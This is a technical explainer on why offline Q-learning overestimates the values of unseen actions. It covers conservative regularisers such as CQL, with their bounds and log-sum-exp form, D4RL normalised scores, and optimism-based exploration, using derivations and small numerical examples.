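# Conservative and optimistic regularisers in Q-learning, and the uniform random policy as a baseline

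## Why Q-learning overrates actions missing from its data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act over many steps. Q-learning, one of its best-known methods, was introduced by Christopher Watkins in 1989. It estimates the long-run reward that will follow each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The estimates tend to be too high, sometimes absurdly so, for actions that are missing from the training data. One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that pushes the estimates for those actions down. Some methods reverse the term's sign to push estimates up, so that the agent explores. These added terms are called regularisers, and they are hard to judge without knowing why Q-learning overrates the missing actions.

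### States, actions and Q-values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. In a state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s'|s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now, and the goal is a policy that maximises

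$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The Q-value of an action is the same sum for an agent that starts in $s$, takes $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

A Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, and Q-learning turns this identity into a training signal. For each recorded transition $(s,a,r,s')$ it computes the Bellman target

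$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and adjusts a neural network so as to shrink the squared Bellman error

$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded transitions and $y$ counts as a constant during the update. The target contains another of the network's own estimates. Building targets this way is known as bootstrapping.

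Finding the maximum is easy with ten actions and hard when an action is a vector of joint torques. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output actions with high Q-values, while the Q-network (the critic) uses the actor's choice in place of the maximum:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s')}[Q(s',a')], \qquad \pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)].$$

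Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm of this kind, also adds a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices.

Offline learning trains on a fixed dataset, whereas online learning collects new transitions as it trains. The dataset came from another policy or mixture of policies, called the behaviour policy, $\beta$, such as a hospital's doctors or an earlier controller of the same robot. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this approach is appealing in healthcare or driving, where letting a half-trained policy act is dangerous but records of past decisions already exist. An action is out of distribution in a given state if $\beta$ never or hardly ever took it there.

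### How the error gets in

For each transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in the data, the loss pulls $Q(s,a)$ towards a target. That target depends on $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the current policy would take in $s'$. But $\beta$ may never have taken $a'$ in $s'$. In that case, no term of the loss compares $Q(s',a')$ with a target, so the network extrapolates its value from other inputs.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that extrapolation can err in either direction, and they attribute the upward bias to the maximisation. Suppose the network overrates one missing action by 5 and underrates another, equally good one by 5. The maximisation may well select the first but will not select the second, so only the overestimate can reach a target. An actor has the same effect, since gradient ascent on $Q$ moves it towards the critic's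 highest outputs, and where there is no data, nothing corrects those outputs if they are too high.

Bootstrapping then carries the error backwards. The inflated target raises $Q(s,a)$, and this is an action that the dataset does contain. $Q(s,a)$ in turn can enter the target of the transition that led into $s$, and so on towards the start of the trajectory. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote this down as a recursion. Let $e_k(s,a)$ be the distance between the estimate and the optimal Q-value after $k$ rounds of training, and $b_k(s,a)$ the size of the Bellman error that remains in round $k$. Then

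$$e_k(s,a) \le \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}[e_{k-1}(s',a')] + b_k(s,a).$$

Each iteration carries over the old errors, reduced only by the discount factor, and adds new ones. The new error $b_k$ is likely to be large for out-of-distribution actions, because training never directly reduces it there.

The 2019 paper called the problem bootstrapping error; Fujimoto and colleagues had already described much the same thing as extrapolation error. The 2019 paper's algorithm, BEAR, and Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, BCQ, both restrict the policy to actions that $\beta$ might plausibly have taken. The diagnosis has lasted better than either algorithm. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) and *SMAC* (2026) both still start from it. *SMAC* adds that the error reinforces itself, because the inflated value makes the policy more likely to choose the bad action, and that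 choice sets the next target.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou et al., 2020), which introduced CQL, points out that training never evaluates $Q$ at an unfamiliar state. The next state $s'$ always comes from the data, and only the action $a'$ may not have been recorded there. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the trained policy acts and drifts away from the recorded trajectories. A correction during training can therefore be limited to actions, as in CQL, which lowers the Q-values of actions from a chosen distribution.

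### Ten actions worth nothing

The size of the bias is easy to work out in a case that goes back to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. Take a state with ten actions, each truly worth 0. The estimates carry independent errors, uniform on $[-1,1]$, so every one of them is right on average. The largest of $n$ independent uniform draws from $[0,1]$ averages $n/(n+1)$, and stretching the interval to $[-1,1]$ gives

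$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] = \frac{2n}{n+1} - 1 = \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

For ten actions that is 9/11, or about 0.82, where the true maximum is 0.

Now let the same thing happen in every state along the way. If $M$ is the overestimate of a state's maximum, the next state's overestimate arrives with weight $\gamma$ and a fresh 0.82 comes on top:

$$M = \tfrac{9}{11} + \gamma M \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = \frac{9/11}{1-\gamma}.$$

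With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is about 82, even though no action ever earns a reward. $M$ approaches it slowly and is about 52 after 100 backups.

In the offline setting, the data determines some of the ten estimates accurately. Suppose nine are exact and equal, and the estimate for the one missing action has an error centred on their shared value. The maximum then exceeds that value by the missing action's error when the error is positive, and by nothing otherwise, so the average overestimate is 1/4. Compounded at the same discount, one missing action per state is enough to produce an overestimate of 25.

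The bias is largest when all actions have the same true value. Thrun and Schwartz show that it vanishes when the best action's value exceeds the others by more than the errors can make up. They expected the bias to be small in games, where few moves are good, and near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally useful. In their simulated robot task, the only positive reward was 1, for reaching the goal, yet with one type of network the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more.

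*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on overestimation without assuming that the errors are independent. If $m$ actions are equally good, and their errors sum to zero with mean square $C$, the maximum is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever the source of the errors. The paper also points out that raising all the values by the same amount would change neither the ranking of the actions nor the policy, which is relevant to any method that adds to Q-values or subtracts from them. In offline training, the loss keeps the values of recorded actions near their targets but leaves those of missing actions unconstrained, so the overrating is uneven and the ranking goes wrong.

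Their remedy, Double DQN, selects the action with one network and evaluates it with another, so an action overrated by chance in the first may not be overrated in the second. It made value estimates on Atari games much more accurate and improved scores on several of them. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial because the two networks are not fully separate. Offline training adds another obstacle because both networks train on the same dataset, and the data give neither any evidence about a missing action.

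### Soft actor-critic on a fixed dataset

*Offline reinforcement learning* (Kumar and Singh, 2021), a blog post that presents CQL, illustrates the failure with soft actor-critic trained on offline datasets. The policy's return is negative in every case, but the critic's estimate of it is extremely high, about $10^{10}$ in some cases. At a discount of 0.99, the agent would have to collect a reward of 100 million at every step to achieve a return that large.

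Errors of a fixed size cannot produce such a number; the ten-action example stops at 82. The errors have to grow with the estimates, which can easily happen when a network extrapolates. Suppose the network values the unseen action that the policy picks 2 per cent above the recorded actions around it. Each backup then multiplies the values by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$, so the discount no longer shrinks them, and an estimate of 1 passes $10^{10}$ after roughly 2,400 backups. This is a toy calculation and not a reconstruction of those runs, but at that discount, any inflation above about 1 per cent per backup makes the estimates grow without limit.

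More data of the same kind does not seem to help. In the 2019 paper, Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on different amounts of expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns were negative and the Q-values huge, and adding samples did not solve the problem. Levine and colleagues call the pattern an "unlearning effect", because the return first improves and then falls sharply as training continues. Overfitting produces a similar curve, but it ought to ease as the dataset grows. Expert data is also narrow, because nearly all the transitions contain the actions an expert takes, however many transitions there are.

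### Why trying the action helps

Online, this kind of overestimate tends to get corrected. The agent takes the overrated action, receives less reward than predicted, and adds the transition to its training data. The loss then includes a term for that action, which lowers its estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that the error can even be useful online, because the optimism accidentally leads the agent to explore. Offline, the agent never takes the action, so it never collects the transition that would correct the estimate.

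Their experiments separate this effect from the mere quantity of data. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and trained agents that never touched the environment in three ways:

- on every transition from another agent's complete training run of a million steps, with a lot of noise in its actions for wide coverage;
- alongside a learning agent, with both drawing on the same growing store of transitions;
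- on a million transitions from an expert.

The passive agent did much worse than the agent behind the data in all three. With expert data, it soon drifted to non-expert actions and its value estimates diverged. The side-by-side run is the most informative because the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset, yet the passive one fell well short in every trial. The obvious difference is that the active agent's choices produced transitions that exposed its own overestimates, while the passive agent overestimated actions that nobody tried.

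Plain Q-learning can still work offline. Levine and colleagues mention QT-Opt, a robot-grasping system that learned effective strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice online improved it considerably. They also note that when $\beta$ is uniformly random, so that every action has the same probability, no actions are out of distribution and ordinary actor-critic algorithms can do very well. How bad the overrating gets depends heavily on how the data were collected, so a fair test of any remedy has to include data collected in different ways.

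### D4RL and the normalised score

The standard test of this sort is D4RL, a collection of offline datasets with simulators for evaluation. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built it partly because earlier work had relied on data from partly trained agents, which made progress hard to measure. It includes mazes, a robot hand with human demonstrations, a kitchen, traffic control and driving. Most comparisons of regularisers lean on the three simplest robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, for which the original release has four kinds of dataset:

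| Dataset | Where the transitions come from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| medium | a soft actor-critic policy, stopped partway through training | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything in the replay buffer up to the point where training reached the medium level | about 101,000 to 201,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and suboptimal data | 2 million |

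*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists a fifth kind, expert, which contains only expert trajectories. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data from the same collection. For the overrating problem, the kinds differ mainly in how many actions they cover. A replay buffer holds the actions of many successive policies, so it is missing fewer actions than data from one expert.

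Returns differ in scale from robot to robot, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

If random actions earn 20 and the expert earns 3,220, a policy that earns 1,620 scores 50. Scores below 0 and above 100 are possible. Every dataset for a given robot uses the same two reference returns, so a score on Hopper medium can be compared with one on Hopper random. Scores are less comparable across domains because the expert is a soft actor-critic agent for these three robots and a hand-designed controller for the simple mazes, while for the ant mazes 100 represents an estimate of the best possible score.

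The word "random" has two meanings here. A score of 0 corresponds to the average return, over 100 episodes, of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. The random datasets come from a randomly initialised network, which may favour some actions over others. A policy that learns from a random dataset and scores 0 therefore does as well as the uniformly random agent, but it may do better or worse than the policy that collected its data.

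Fu and colleagues also set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final measurement. Earlier researchers had tuned their settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which someone with only a dataset cannot do. Since those settings have a large effect on results, a D4RL score means less when they were tuned in the simulator.

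## Lowering the values of unseen actions

CQL keeps the Bellman error and adds a penalty for high Q-values on actions that a chosen policy would take. It does not restrict the policy directly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents this approach as an alternative to estimating the uncertainty of each Q-value. In the CQL paper, Kumar and colleagues report that implementing CQL on top of soft actor-critic takes about 20 lines of code. They build the loss in two stages, each with its own guarantee.

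### The loss in two stages

Let $\mu(a|s)$ be the policy that supplies the actions to penalise, and let the penalty weight $\alpha$ set how strongly the penalty counts against the Bellman error. The simpler version of CQL minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

The states come from the dataset and the actions from $\mu$. Minimising the first term lowers $Q$ for actions to which $\mu$ assigns probability. Minimising the Bellman error counteracts this, but only for actions in the data, which Levine and colleagues describe as "anchored".

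A sensible $\mu$ will also choose many recorded actions, and this loss lowers their values too. The second version therefore subtracts the average Q-value of the actions in the data:

$$\alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)] \Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

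The one-term penalty is the average under $\mu$ alone, and the two-term penalty is the difference between the two averages. A loss without the factor of ½ needs twice the $\alpha$ for the same effect, which is easy to overlook when comparing settings between codebases.

### Why rare actions fall furthest

Suppose that $Q$ is a table, with a separate entry for every state and action. In one state, let $\beta(a)$ be the share of recorded visits that took action $a$, and let $T(a)$ be the average target for that action. Up to a constant, the one-term loss in this state is

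$$\alpha \sum_a \mu(a) Q(a) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \beta(a) \big(Q(a) - T(a)\big)^2.$$

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each $Q(a)$ is zero:

$$\alpha \mu(a) + \beta(a)\big(Q(a) - T(a)\big) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(a) = T(a) - \alpha \frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

The two-term penalty adds $-\alpha\beta(a)$ to the slope, and the solution becomes

$$Q(a) = T(a) - \alpha\, \frac{\mu(a) - \beta(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

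The one-term penalty pushes $Q(a)$ down with a constant force, $\alpha\mu(a)$, however low the value already is. The Bellman error pulls $Q(a)$ back towards its target with a force proportional to its distance from the target and to $\beta(a)$, the action's share of the data. For the same $\alpha\mu(a)$, an action that makes up 1 per cent of the data is therefore pushed ninety times as far below its target as one that makes up 90 per cent.

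Take three actions with a target of 10 each, a uniform $\mu$ and $\alpha = 1$:

| Share of the data, $\beta(a)$ | Q-value with the one-term penalty | Q-value with the two-term penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9.63 | 10.63 |
| 0.09 | 6.30 | 7.30 |
| 0.01 | −23.33 | −22.33 |

Nothing in the targets distinguishes these actions. The whole spread comes from how often $\beta$ took them.

The two columns differ by $\alpha$ in every row, so in tabular Q-learning the subtraction does not change the ranking of actions within a single update. Over many updates, it acts like an extra reward of $\alpha$ per step. If episodes never end, this extra reward adds $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ to every Q-value and does not change the policy. If some actions end the episode early, the extra reward favours actions that keep the episode going, which can change the policy.

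### Two lower bounds

Kumar and colleagues prove that both versions produce lower bounds, though on different quantities. The proofs assume a table and a fixed policy $\pi$. They also allow for sampling error, since a target computed from a handful of transitions may be too high by chance. Write

$$\Delta(s,a) = \frac{C\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

for the most that this error is likely to add, where $n(s,a)$ counts the recorded visits, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $C$ depends on how noisy the environment is and on the confidence required.

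Theorem 3.1 covers the one-term penalty. If $\beta$ at least sometimes takes every action that $\mu$ takes, then with high probability the learned values $\hat{Q}^\pi$ satisfy

$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) \le Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \frac{\mu(a_t|s_t)}{\beta(a_t|s_t)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Delta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with both sums starting from $s$ and $a$. Each is a discounted total along the path that $\pi$ would follow. The first adds up the penalties and the second the possible sampling errors. With a large enough $\alpha$ the penalties win, and every Q-value lies below its true value. As the dataset grows, the sampling error shrinks and a smaller $\alpha$ is enough.

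The guarantee comes with underestimated values even when nothing is out of distribution. If $\mu$, $\pi$ and $\beta$ are all the same policy, the ratio $\mu/\beta$ is 1 at every step, and the values are too low by $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\alpha$ at a discount of 0.99.

Theorem 3.2 covers the two-term penalty with $\mu = \pi$, and it bounds only the average that $\pi$ itself would obtain, $\hat{V}^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a)]$:

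$$\hat{V}^\pi(s) \le V^\pi(s) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D(s_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Delta(s_t)\Big], \qquad D(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\Big).$$

Here $\Delta(s)$ uses the number of visits to the state. For the bound to work, $D(s)$ must not be negative, which is not obvious, because $\pi/\beta - 1$ is negative for every action that $\pi$ takes less often than $\beta$. Expanding a square settles it. Both policies sum to 1, so

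$$\sum_a \frac{(\pi - \beta)^2}{\beta} = \sum_a \frac{\pi^2}{\beta} - 2\sum_a \pi + \sum_a \beta = \sum_a \frac{\pi^2}{\beta} - 1 = D(s).$$

Each term is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum cannot be negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ and $\beta$ agree on every action. This sum is called the chi-squared divergence. With $\pi = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\beta = (0.9, 0.1)$ it is 1.78, while the one-term penalty is 2.78. The one-term penalty is always larger by 1 per step, so the second bound is tighter.

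The two-term change in $Q$ averages to zero under $\beta$, because the rises and falls cancel, and to $-\alpha D(s)$ under $\pi$. Each update therefore widens the gap between the two averages by $\alpha D(s)$, which is useful when the network overrates unfamiliar actions. Kumar and colleagues also show that, when $Q$ is stored in a table, choosing a policy by these values is equivalent to maximising the return estimated from the dataset minus $\alpha D(s)$ at every state visited, so the policy is penalised for straying from $\beta$.

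The drawback of the tighter bound is that individual actions may be overestimated. Rawat (2026) stresses in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that Theorem 3.2 bounds only the average value under the policy, not the values of individual actions. In the first row of the table above, for example, the Q-value is 10.63 against a target of 10. However, since $\pi/\beta$ is never negative, an update can raise an action's value at most $\alpha$ above its target, and the target depends on next-state averages that the theorem keeps low.

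To cancel the sampling error, $\alpha$ must exceed an amount proportional to $1/D(s)$ in the worst state. As $\pi$ approaches $\beta$ in any state, $D(s)$ goes to zero there and the required $\alpha$ grows without limit. Where the two policies are identical, there is no penalty to offset rewards that are high by chance in the dataset. The guarantee of a bound for large enough $\alpha$ therefore excludes such states, although the only error left there is sampling error.

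$D(s)$ has no upper limit either. If $\pi$ always takes an action that makes up 1 per cent of the data, $D(s) = 99$; at 0.1 per cent it is 999. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that CQL does not directly limit this growth. Their method computes targets from several consecutive recorded steps, which in effect evaluates a mixture that follows $\beta$ with weight $\lambda$ and $\pi$ with weight $1-\lambda$. The penalty averages to zero under $\beta$, so the average penalty under the mixture is only $(1-\lambda)D(s)$. They prove a version of Theorem 3.2 for the mixture.

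Measurements on real networks agree with the direction of both theorems. On three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared the value each algorithm predicted for its policy with the return the policy actually earned:

| Dataset | CQL with a two-term penalty | CQL with the one-term penalty | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-expert | −43.20 | −151.36 | 65.93 |
| medium-replay | −10.93 | −22.87 | 1,399.46 |
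| medium | −7.48 | −156.70 | 4.32 |

Negative numbers are underestimates. Both versions of CQL underestimated the true values, the two-term version by much less, while BEAR, which restricts the policy instead of the values, overestimated them every time. The minimum over an ensemble of 20 Q-networks was still too high by thousands on all three datasets. The tabular theory would predict a constant difference between the two CQL columns if $\alpha$ were the same and episodes never ended. The actual differences range from 12 to 149, so the theory predicts the sign of the error better than its size. The paper extends the bound to linear function approximation and to an idealised model of very wide networks, but leaves a rigorous analysis of ordinary deep networks to future work.

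### Actions with no data at all

Every formula so far divides by $\beta(a|s)$, which is zero for an action that the dataset never contains. The derivation assumes that every action has positive probability in the data at each recorded state. For zero counts, Kumar and colleagues substitute a large finite number into the sampling-error term, which keeps $\Delta$ finite but leaves the ratio $\mu/\beta$ undefined.

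With continuous actions, the assumption fails at almost every state, because a robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice and the dataset usually holds only one action for each. *Q-Transformer* (2023), which divides each action dimension into discrete bins, therefore treats $\beta$ as certain to take the logged action and spreads the penalised distribution evenly over all the others. The two distributions never overlap, so the ratio of their probabilities is always zero or infinite. The approximation is crude, as the paper acknowledges, but it worked well in practice with a penalty weight of 1.

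When Q-values are stored in a table, the loss for an unseen action has no Bellman error term. Only $\alpha\mu(a)Q(a)$ remains, which is linear in $Q(a)$ and has no minimum, so gradient descent lowers the value by the same amount at every step of training. With $\alpha = 1$, $\mu(a) = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.001, the value drops by 500 in the first million steps and another 500 in the second. The result is a valid lower bound, but it depends on the length of the run, not on anything about the action.

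A neural network lessens the fall in values because lowering $Q$ at an unseen action also tends to lower it at similar recorded actions, where the Bellman error counteracts the change. Clipping Q-values to the range that the rewards allow would stop them from falling below that range, and ending training early would limit the fall. The fall also depends on $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the current policy, the actor moves away from an action as its value drops, and the penalty shifts to other actions. A fixed $\mu$, such as the uniform random policy, keeps the penalty on the same actions.

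*RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) describes CQL's pessimism about unseen actions as "unbounded" and illustrates it with a toy problem that has one state and in which each action is a point in a square. Points inside a central circle earn 1, the recorded failures lie to the right of the circle and earn 0, and much of the square contains no data. After the same amount of training, CQL's Q-values and their slopes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other methods. This matters in practice because the actor follows these slopes uphill, so a very steep one can change it a lot in a single update.

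They found a similar but milder effect when training a robot policy to stack cubes in simulation. During the offline phase, CQL produced the largest spikes in slope of any method they tried. A variant that stops lowering values once they reach a floor produced smaller spikes, which supports their explanation. But CQL's spikes also shrank before the offline phase ended. So with a network, the missing minimum did not make the slopes grow throughout training, and the danger was greatest when stopping near the peak.

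### From an entropy bonus to log-sum-exp

Theorem 3.2 asks for $\mu = \pi$, but during training the policy changes all the time. Kumar and colleagues instead choose the $\mu$ that makes the penalty as large as possible, so that the pressure always falls on whichever actions currently look best. Without any restriction, this $\mu$ would put all its probability on the single highest Q-value. A bonus for entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\mu) = -\sum_a \mu(a)\ln\mu(a)$, spreads it out:

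$$\max_\mu \; \sum_a \mu(a) Q(a) + \mathcal{H}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \mu(a) = 1.$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the slope in $\mu(a)$ to zero gives $Q(a) - \ln \mu(a) - 1 - \lambda = 0$. So $\ln\mu(a)$ equals $Q(a)$ plus a constant, and normalising yields the softmax

$$\mu^*(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}.$$

Since $Q(a) - \ln\mu^*(a) = \ln Z$ for every action, the maximum is simply $\ln Z$. Putting it in place of the average under $\mu$ gives the version called CQL(H):

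$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta(\cdot|s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, which implementations estimate from sampled actions.

The paper's general formula prints the bonus outside the bracket that $\alpha$ multiplies. Rederiving the penalty from the formula as printed gives $\log\sum_a e^{\alpha Q(a)}$, which differs from the CQL(H) penalty. CQL(H) follows only if the bonus is $\alpha\mathcal{H}(\mu)$.

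The variant CQL(ρ) replaces the entropy term with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\rho$, so the maximising distribution is proportional to $\rho(a)e^{Q(a)}$. If $\rho$ is uniform, this reduces to CQL(H), because the divergence equals the negative entropy plus a constant. Kumar and colleagues found that using the previous policy as $\rho$ can be more stable when actions have many dimensions.

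The slope of $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$ with respect to $Q(a)$ is the softmax probability $\mu^*(a)$, so the whole penalty pushes each action's value down with force $\alpha(\mu^*(a) - \beta(a))$. Take two actions with $Q = (1, 0)$ and $\beta = (0.1, 0.9)$, which give $\mu^* = (0.73, 0.27)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty pushes the first action's value down with force 0.63 and the second's up with the same force. The log-sum-exp term alone pushes the first action's value down almost three times as hard as the second's, so the push is not uniform, contrary to Rawat's description.

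The uneven push also weakens as an unseen action's value falls, because the action's softmax weight falls with it. In a repeat of the earlier calculation, one recorded action is held at 0 and an unseen one starts at 0, so its initial weight is again 0.5. After a million steps of size 0.001, the unseen action has reached about −6.9, where a constant push would have taken it to −500. A second million steps lower it by only another 0.7. There is still no minimum, but the fall is logarithmic instead of linear. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the log-sum-exp as better controlled in practice than the linear penalty, because it concentrates on high-valued actions.

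That paper also includes a temperature $\tau$, writing the term as $\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}]$, where $\mu$ is now used only to propose candidate actions. As $\tau$ shrinks, the term approaches the maximum Q-value over the candidates, and as $\tau$ grows, it approaches their plain average. With uniform proposals and $Q = (1,0)$, the term's gradient puts weights of almost exactly $(1, 0)$ on the two Q-values at $\tau = 0.1$ and about $(0.52, 0.48)$ at $\tau = 10$. The linear penalty is the high-temperature limit of the log-sum-exp, so an implementation can move gradually between them by changing $\tau$.

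The actor usually differs from the softmax $\mu^*$, so Theorem 3.2 does not apply directly. By Theorem 3.3, the policy's estimated value is still a lower bound if the actor stays close enough to the softmax of the current Q-values, which in practice means that the actor must change slowly. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the actor a learning rate of 0.00003, compared with 0.0001 or 0.0003 for the critic.

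### When the penalty turns into imitation

The push in CQL(H) stops only when $\mu^* = \beta$, that is, when the softmax of the Q-values reproduces the behaviour policy. This is no coincidence. Behavioural cloning, the plain imitation of recorded actions, trains a policy to give those actions high probability. *SQIL* (2019), a paper on imitation learning, writes the cloning loss for a softmax policy as

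$$-\Big(Q(s,a) - \log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}\Big),$$

summed over the demonstrations. Averaged over the data, this is exactly the CQL(H) penalty. The loss of CQL(H) is therefore a Bellman error plus $\alpha$ times an imitation loss, and $\alpha$ decides which of them dominates.

*Know Your Boundaries* (2022) argues that a CQL $\alpha$ large enough to rule out unsupported actions may leave a policy that merely mimics the dataset. The two-action example shows that this can happen even at a small $\alpha$. Suppose the targets are fixed at $(1, 0)$, so that the first action is better by 1, and the loss is minimised. The agent prefers the worse action once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.225, and at $\alpha = 1$ the Q-values are about $(-0.77, 0.20)$. This happens even though the better action is in the data, where $\beta$ took it one time in ten.

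The reversal comes sooner when the data is more lopsided and later when the difference in value is larger. Choi and Xu raise the same concern about datasets full of failed attempts, where the common actions are often the bad ones. *Know Your Boundaries* proposes a penalty that excludes only actions outside the support of $\beta$ and treats the rest equally. The first action would then keep its value of 1, provided the method can distinguish a rare action from an absent one.

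## Reversing the sign to encourage exploration

An agent that can still collect data may be better off with Q-values that are too high, because acting on an overestimate produces the data that corrects it. Suppose the agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns 0.8 on average, but a few unlucky tries have left its estimate at 0.3. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never try the second one again, and loses 0.3 per round on average. If the estimate had been 1.2, the agent would have tried the action, and the estimate would have come down to about 0.8. Even if the overrated action is bad, the agent loses reward only on the few tries it takes for the estimate to drop below 0.5.

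The same optimism is harmful on a fixed dataset. In the CQL example, three actions each have a target of 10. Reversing the sign of the one-term penalty gives the actions with 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the data Q-values of 10.37, 13.70 and 43.33, so the agent prefers the action with the least data. Online, the agent would take that action, and its Q-value would fall as its share of the data grew, reaching 11 at a one-third share. Offline, the share stays at 1 per cent and the Q-value stays inflated, so the reversed term increases the overestimation that CQL suppresses.

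### Why maximum likelihood settles too low

The case for optimism predates deep learning. In *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, Kumar and Becker (1982) studied an agent that does not know its environment's transition probabilities. (This is P. R. Kumar, not the Kumar of the CQL paper.) The obvious strategy is to estimate the probabilities by maximum likelihood, act as if the estimate were true, and re-estimate as data arrives. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) explain why this strategy can fail in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*.

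Let $p$ be the true transition probabilities, $J(\theta,\pi)$ the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$ under probabilities $\theta$, and $J^*(\theta)$ the best average that any policy achieves under $\theta$. Suppose the estimates settle on $\hat\theta$, whose optimal policy is $\hat\pi$. From then on the agent only sees what happens under $\hat\pi$, so $\hat\theta$ has to be right about that and may be wrong about everything else. Therefore

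$$J^*(\hat\theta) = J(\hat\theta,\hat\pi) = J(p,\hat\pi) \le J^*(p).$$

Maximum likelihood can settle on a model that promises too little, as in the example with two actions, but never on one that promises too much. Kumar and Becker's remedy is to add a bonus for models with a high optimal reward:

$$\theta_t = \arg\max_\theta \big\{ \ell(\theta; t) + \eta(t)\, g(J^*(\theta)) \big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the first $t$ steps and $g$ is any strictly increasing positive function. The weight $\eta(t)$ must grow without limit, but more slowly than $t$. Evidence against a model that mispredicts what the agent sees builds up in proportion to $t$, so the bonus cannot override it. Between models that predict the observations equally well, the bonus decides. In the limit $J^*(\hat\theta) \ge J^*(p)$, which turns the inequality above into an equality and makes $\hat\pi$ optimal.

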